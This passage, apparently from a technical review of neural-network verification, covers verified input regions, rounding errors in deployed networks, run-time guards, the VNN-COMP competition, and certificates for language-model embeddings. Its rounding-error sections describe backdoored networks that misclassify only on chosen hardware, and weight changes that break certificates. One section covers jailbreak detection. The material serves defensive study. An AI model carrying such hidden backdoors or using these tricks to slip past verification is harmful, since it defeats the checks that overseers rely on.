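| LEVIS, faster solver | Balls | Every input, if the fixed ReLU states are right | A smooth problem and a small exact one | 784 and 3,072 |
| Complete activation patterns | Convex polytopes | Every input | The number of patterns | 2 and 4, for the exact method |
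| PREMAP | Polytopes that don't overlap | Every input | The number of splits | 2 to 784 |
| ε-ProVe | Boxes | At least 99.5% of each box, with 99.9% confidence | Samples per box and the number of boxes | 2 to 22 |

The results with hundreds of inputs all concern small balls, or a ball around a single image. None of these experiments mapped a label across the whole space of images. For systems with a handful of physical inputs, PREMAP seems the best default, because its polytopes come with proofs and fit the valid region more closely than balls do. However, a ball or a box is easier for an expert to inspect, because a limit such as "speed between 200 and 300" has a direct meaning, while a polytope's limits may involve a weighted sum of all the inputs.

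Sampling is much faster than proof, so ε-ProVe could propose boxes and a complete verifier could then check each one, splitting any that contain a counterexample. Irfan and colleagues' verifier typically needed three seconds per box on smaller networks. At that rate, checking all 2,462 boxes from the ACAS Xu test would take about two hours.

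## What a verified region shows about a deployed classifier

Suppose an engineer has run those checks and stored the boxes that passed. Each comes with a proof that a mathematical function f gives one label throughout. An aircraft, however, runs a program on sensor readings. To conclude that the program's advisory is right at a given moment, the engineer needs four more facts:

- The program outputs the same label as f.
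- The code that prepares the readings for the network does what the verifier assumed.
- The prepared input lies in a stored region.
- The region's label is correct for every input in it.

The last fact is the assumption that the true label is constant across the region, which comes from data or an expert. The others depend on the software, the hardware and the inputs the classifier receives in use.

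### From sensor readings to a stored region

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, give an example of a stored region for ACAS Xu. An input x belongs to it if

|x₁ − 0.19| + |x₂ − 0.31| + |x₃ − 0.28| + |x₄ − 0.33| + |x₅ − 0.33| ≤ 0.28,

and the network then advises "clear of conflict". The five numbers are the intruder's distance, two angles and two speeds, all rescaled. The input (0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40) is 0.18 from the centre, so it is inside. The input (0.35, 0.41, 0.28, 0.38, 0.33) is 0.31 away and therefore outside, although none of its coordinates differs from the centre by more than 0.16.

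This is one of 177 regions that Păsăreanu and colleagues report, of which 125 are safe against every wrong label and 52 against particular ones. They got their labelled data by running the network on a grid of inputs and then verifying its advisories, so the label "clear of conflict" is only as reliable as that check.

The inequality applies to rescaled numbers, so the raw readings it covers depend on the rescaling. If g is the preprocessing and z the raw reading, the guarantee is that f(g(z)) = l whenever g(z) lies in the region. If the deployed code divides the distance by the wrong constant, the proof is still correct, but the program may place a nearby aircraft in a region meant for distant ones. George and colleagues list mismatched preprocessing among the ordinary bugs that let a program run normally while the verifier certifies a different computation.

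Sensors also make errors. The network's label depends on the measured input x, but the correct advisory depends on the aircraft's real situation, y. If x is at distance d from the centre of a ball with radius r, the label is also right for y as long as the measurement error is at most r − d. For the input inside the ACAS Xu region, that allows an error of 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10. An engineer with noisy sensors can account for this by shrinking the radius of every stored ball by the largest expected error.

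### Rounding and the order of operations

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give two examples of the consequences:

- In double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1.
- The sum (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

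Engineers often can't control the order of additions, because parallel hardware splits a long sum into parts and can combine them in a different order on each run. The same network can therefore give slightly different scores for the same input. Szász and colleagues treat the deployed network's output as the set of all results that could occur. They call a verifier practically sound only if its bounds hold for that whole set.

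Even a verifier that accounts for its own rounding errors can produce bounds that hold for the theoretical network but not for the deployed one. Suppose a verifier adds 2⁵³, −2⁵³ and 1 in that order, rounding its lower bound down and its upper bound up. It gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the real sum. A deployed program that adds 2⁵³ and 1 first gets a total of 0, which is outside the interval.

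To show how far a deployed network can differ from its theoretical version, Szász and colleagues built networks with backdoors that depend on the hardware and software. A neuron that computes a sum like the ones above outputs different numbers when the precision or the order of addition changes, and later layers can use the difference to switch the labels. The theoretical network looks normal, but the deployed network misclassifies most inputs in one chosen environment. Every verifier they tested failed to bound these networks correctly.

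Such a backdoor requires an attacker who can design the weights and knows where the network will run. It is a real concern for anyone who downloads a network from a stranger, but much less of one for a team that trained its own. Szász and colleagues also cite work in which reordering operations alone produced adversarial inputs. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding error, as one way to make practically sound verification possible.

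### Leaving room for rounding errors

A region proof can allow for rounding if the errors have a known limit. Suppose rounding changes each score by at most D anywhere in the region. The deployed margin is then at least the exact margin minus 2D. If the verifier proves that the exact margin is above 2D throughout, the deployed network also gives the expected label throughout. The solver only has to search for an input with

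sₜ(x) ≥ sₗ(x) − 2D

instead of sₜ(x) ≥ sₗ(x). Uddin and colleagues do something similar for their certified edits. They estimate the rounding error in their models at about 10⁻¹³ and prove the certificates for their toy model again with a slack of 10⁻⁹.

Finding D is harder. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, finds it for certificates based on a Lipschitz constant L. These certificates usually understate the distance to the nearest label change, so one might expect the unused distance to absorb any rounding errors.

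Murray tested this idea on an existing certifier that has a formal proof of correctness and calculates with exact fractions. For each of three image networks, a search found 30 pairs of inputs that contradicted the certificates. But the certified radii in these cases were about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the radii researchers normally use for these networks, the search found no test image whose certificate was wrong.

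An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. With exact arithmetic, the two changes cancel almost perfectly and the certificates stay the same. In floating point, the large numbers make rounding errors about a million times as big. Murray made similar changes to the other two networks.

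| Network | Certified test images with a counterexample | Share of certified images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 24 | 0.25% |
| Clothing | 204 | 2.5% |
| Small colour photographs | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers may be higher, since the search could have missed some. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the change.

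Murray's own certifier adds a limit on the rounding error over the whole ball. Increasing L would not be enough, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close. The certifier also checks that no number grows too large for the format. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted and took milliseconds per input, including on a table of 500,000 test cases. Allowing for rounding eliminated few certificates except on the colour photographs, and measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of those.

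Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proofs don't cover the Python program that issues the certificates, so a bug there could still produce a false certificate. The theory also assumes that the hardware uses standard rounding for each operation, and it covers only simple layered networks with activations such as ReLU that add no rounding of their own. The certificates apply to L2 balls around single inputs, but a bound on rounding errors over a larger region would serve the same purpose there.

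### Checking the network that runs

A verifier must also analyse the same network that is deployed. Engineers usually train a network in one program and export it to a file for the verifier. Some exporters record only the operations the network performs in one sample run, so the file omits any branch that run doesn't take. A proof about the exported network may then not hold for the deployed one.

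TorchLean, a system by George and colleagues, is meant to close this gap. It represents a network as a graph of operations in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, and uses the same graph to run the network and to bound its outputs. An outside verifier can supply a certificate, but Lean checks it against the graph before accepting it, so users don't have to trust the verifier.

They still have to trust the code that runs on the graphics processor. TorchLean can use such code for speed, but labels it as external and unverified. The proof therefore covers the graph, but not necessarily the numbers the processor returns. This is still a clear improvement, because the remaining assumptions are written down in one place.

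### Verified regions as run-time guards

Even if the proof holds fully for the deployed program, it covers only inputs inside the verified regions. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore propose run-time guards that check whether each input lies in a stored region. If it does, the system uses the label. Otherwise, it takes a fail-safe action.

In a safe region, the guard can return the stored label without running the network. Running it anyway is a useful check, because a different label would reveal a fault such as damaged weights or wrong preprocessing. In a targeted safe region, the network is still needed because the guarantee rules out only the target label. The guard can raise an alarm if the network outputs that label.

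Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate the need for guards with a car that must stop within three seconds of seeing a red light. They split this requirement into two contracts. The first requires the braking system and vehicle to stop the car within three seconds whenever the classifier outputs "red". The second requires the classifier to output "red" for every image in certain verified regions. If both contracts hold, the car stops for every red light whose image falls in one of those regions. The image of a red light in fog may fall outside all of them, and then the contracts don't guarantee that the car will stop.

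A guard that treats every image outside the verified regions as "red" would extend the guarantee to all red lights, but the car would also stop at every green light outside those regions. If the regions contain as few new images as the stored balls around MNIST digits do, the car would stop at almost every green light. The value of a guard depends on how many real inputs its regions contain.

The fallback must also be safe, which can be hard to ensure. A car can often slow down and stop, though that is risky on a motorway. An aircraft near an intruder has no fallback that is always safe, because both turning and flying straight can lead to a collision. It could use the original lookup table, but then it would have to store the 2 GB of data that the networks were meant to replace.

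Grese and Pasareanu also suggest using regions as guards. In addition, they propose giving the regions to a safety controller in searchable form, as a measure of confidence in the network's predictions. They present both as possibilities and report no deployed system that does either.

Other projects build their safeguards from different information. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes DeepDECS, a method that designs a controller by combining network verification with uncertainty estimates. The controller is based on a Markov model, which gives the probability of each change in the system's state. The paper also mentions guards for aircraft that use cameras to taxi. In that work, the analysis of the whole system replaces the network with a table of how often the network confuses each pair of classes.

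### Confidence outside the regions

Outside the regions, a fallback could be to use the network's label only when its confidence is high. This makes sense if the confidence is calibrated, meaning labels given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest a related condition inside the regions, where the network must give the expected label with uncertainty below some threshold.

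Calibration holds only on average, so if a calibrated classifier labels 1,000 inputs with 99% confidence, about ten of the labels will be wrong, and the confidence scores can't be used to tell which ten. The average may not hold for inputs outside the regions, which tend to be unusual, so an engineer should measure calibration on them separately. Calibration also doesn't protect against attackers, who can search for inputs that get wrong labels with high confidence. Cullen and colleagues note that networks often give adversarial examples high confidence.

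Conformal prediction, a more formal statistical method, outputs a set of labels instead of one. It uses a sample of labelled inputs to choose the sets so that, say, 95% of them contain the correct label. This guarantee holds for samples of limited size and for any network, as long as new inputs come from the same source as the sample. But the 95% is again an average, so the failures could all be images taken at night.

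A guard can combine proofs with statistical evidence. Suppose 70% of real inputs fall in safe regions, and the system is wrong on 1% of the rest. If the proofs and their assumptions hold, the system makes no errors in the safe regions, so its overall error rate is 0.3 × 1%, or 0.3%. This rate is an estimate that needs updating when conditions change.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives the best view of what current tools attempt. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also won in 2025. Like PREMAP, it combines linear bounds with splitting. It runs on graphics processors, which makes it much faster than solvers such as Reluplex.

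The benchmarks still include ACAS Xu. Others involve photographs in 100 classes, a large image network called VGG-16 and a vision transformer. The tools can't necessarily verify every network in the competition, because a tool that runs out of time just gets no points. The time limits are also short. All the queries in one benchmark share six hours, or 3.6 minutes each for 100 queries, whereas DeepSafe allowed 12 hours for a single cluster.

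Many of these queries concern small balls around test images, but the format can also express region guarantees because it allows boxes of any size and unions of boxes. The 2026 version can describe several runs of the same network in one query, which global robustness requires.

Under the scoring rules, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong result loses 150. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore score points if no other tool finds a counterexample, so a high score doesn't prove that a tool is sound.

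Rounding has complicated even this check. In 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP found inputs that violated the property on one machine but not on another. They computed the results with and without a small tolerance, and adding it swapped fifth and sixth place. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance also causes problems. If it slightly enlarges the input region, one tool may correctly prove the original region safe while another correctly finds a violation just outside it.

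For 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly inside the region. If the network's output for a counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

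In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of PyRAT, which came third, state that it maintains floating-point soundness. By the standard of Szász and colleagues, that is enough only if PyRAT's bounds also hold for the order of operations and the precision used in deployment. Another tool, NNV, offers a method based on conformal prediction for networks too large for its exact methods, but this method gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

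Lipschitz certificates work on much larger networks because the check is much simpler. According to Murray, recent work has applied them to models with billions of parameters. These certificates each cover the area around a single input.

### Regions in the embedding spaces of language models

Verifiers need numerical inputs, so text must first be converted into numbers. A language model does this by splitting text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looking up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Researchers can then define balls around embeddings as they do around images.

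Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, certifies a small classifier that flags harmful text. It reads one embedding u at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state x:

xₜ = A·xₜ₋₁ + B·uₜ.

Let each coordinate of every embedding change by at most δ. Write ‖A‖ for the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and ‖B‖ likewise. If ‖A‖ is below 1, the state can never move by more than

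δ·‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖),

however long the text is. With δ = 0.01 and ‖B‖ = 1, this limit is 0.1 when ‖A‖ is 0.9, but 1 when ‖A‖ is 0.99. Training the classifier to keep ‖A‖ below 1 raised the share of certified comments from 41% to 59%.

Thapliyal calls this condition the exact threshold for certification, but it is sufficient and not necessary. Suppose A has the rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). Then ‖A‖ is 2, but A² = 0, so the effect of any change disappears after two steps and the possible movement stays limited.

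The paper also tests a more complex classifier on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. This classifier detected about 99% of the harmful prompts in two collections it had not seen in training, but a simple linear classifier did as well or better. The formal result covers only the basic model above, so these detection rates are test results and don't guarantee anything about whole regions.

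Uddin and colleagues prove their results for every token sequence in a small task and for all changes to the embeddings within a ball. They use an exact solver for their simplest transformers and bounds for a small transformer with the standard components. Using bounds lets them change about nine times as many coordinates at once.

Uddin and colleagues also show why testing cannot replace such proofs. After one edit, a skill seemed to be gone at all 40,401 points of a grid and on 300 random inputs, but the solver found that it remained in a band 0.0006 wide that passed between the grid points. They built this network by hand, but a search of trained networks found three more cases. In those cases, the regions where the skill remained made up less than 1.5 millionths of the input space, so they matter only if someone is looking for them.

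### Why a ball of embeddings is not a set of sentences

A ball around a sentence's embeddings contains infinitely many points, but only finitely many correspond to sentences, because the vocabulary is finite. If the radius δ is 0.1 and the nearest other token differs by 0.5 in some coordinate, the ball contains no sentence except the original. A certificate for this ball is correct, but it doesn't cover any change of wording.

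Thapliyal suggests that changes to the embeddings capture synonyms and paraphrases. This is true only if δ is large enough to reach them, and the paper adds that relating δ to actual edits requires a separate calibration. A paraphrase often has a different number of tokens, in which case it isn't in the ball at any radius. A larger ball may also contain words that change the true label, since words with different meanings, such as "safe" and "unsafe", can have similar embeddings if they appear in similar contexts.

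A guarantee about text can instead start from a list of permitted edits. Suppose a sentence has ten words and each has five acceptable synonyms. That gives 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions. At each position, an engineer can draw the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word and its five synonyms, then verify all ten boxes together. A proof then covers all 60 million sentences, provided that each synonym takes up as many tokens as the word it replaces. The proof may fail because of points in the region that aren't sentences, but the region is sure to contain every permitted edit, which a ball may not.

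### Does certification make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. An input that an attacker has altered can still have a certificate, so they conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. A larger certified radius might suggest a cleaner input, but they regard this as a rule of thumb without theoretical support.

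They also warn that certificates may help attackers. An attacker who knows the certified radius knows that no adversarial example lies within that distance, and can start searching further out. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Most certificates also cover a narrow set of threats. A ball of small pixel changes is unlikely to include a rotated image, and a proof about inputs doesn't stop someone from stealing the model. The word "guarantee" may lead a company to skip other protections it still needs.

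These criticisms are strongest when a system certifies each input as it arrives. A deployed system receives only the final input, so it can't determine whether that input started out clean or how far someone has moved it. If the original image is clean and correctly labelled, and the attacker can't exceed the radius, the attack still fails even when the attacker knows the radius.

Stored regions answer part of the objection, since their labels don't depend on the altered input. But if an attacker moves a picture of a red light into a region for green lights, the network will output "green". Either the picture now looks like a green light, or the region's label was wrong for that input. The attack then exploits the camera or the labelling, and a proof about the network can't prevent it.

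A list of verified regions can also help an attacker, because it shows where the network has no guarantee. But keeping the list secret would make it harder for outside experts to check the labels.

An attacker who can't cause a wrong label inside a verified region may still be able to exploit the guard by pushing inputs outside all the regions, triggering the fallback repeatedly. If the fallback is to stop the car, a sticker on a traffic light could block a junction without causing any misclassification. The engineer has to test the fallback against such attacks separately, because the region proofs don't cover the fallback.
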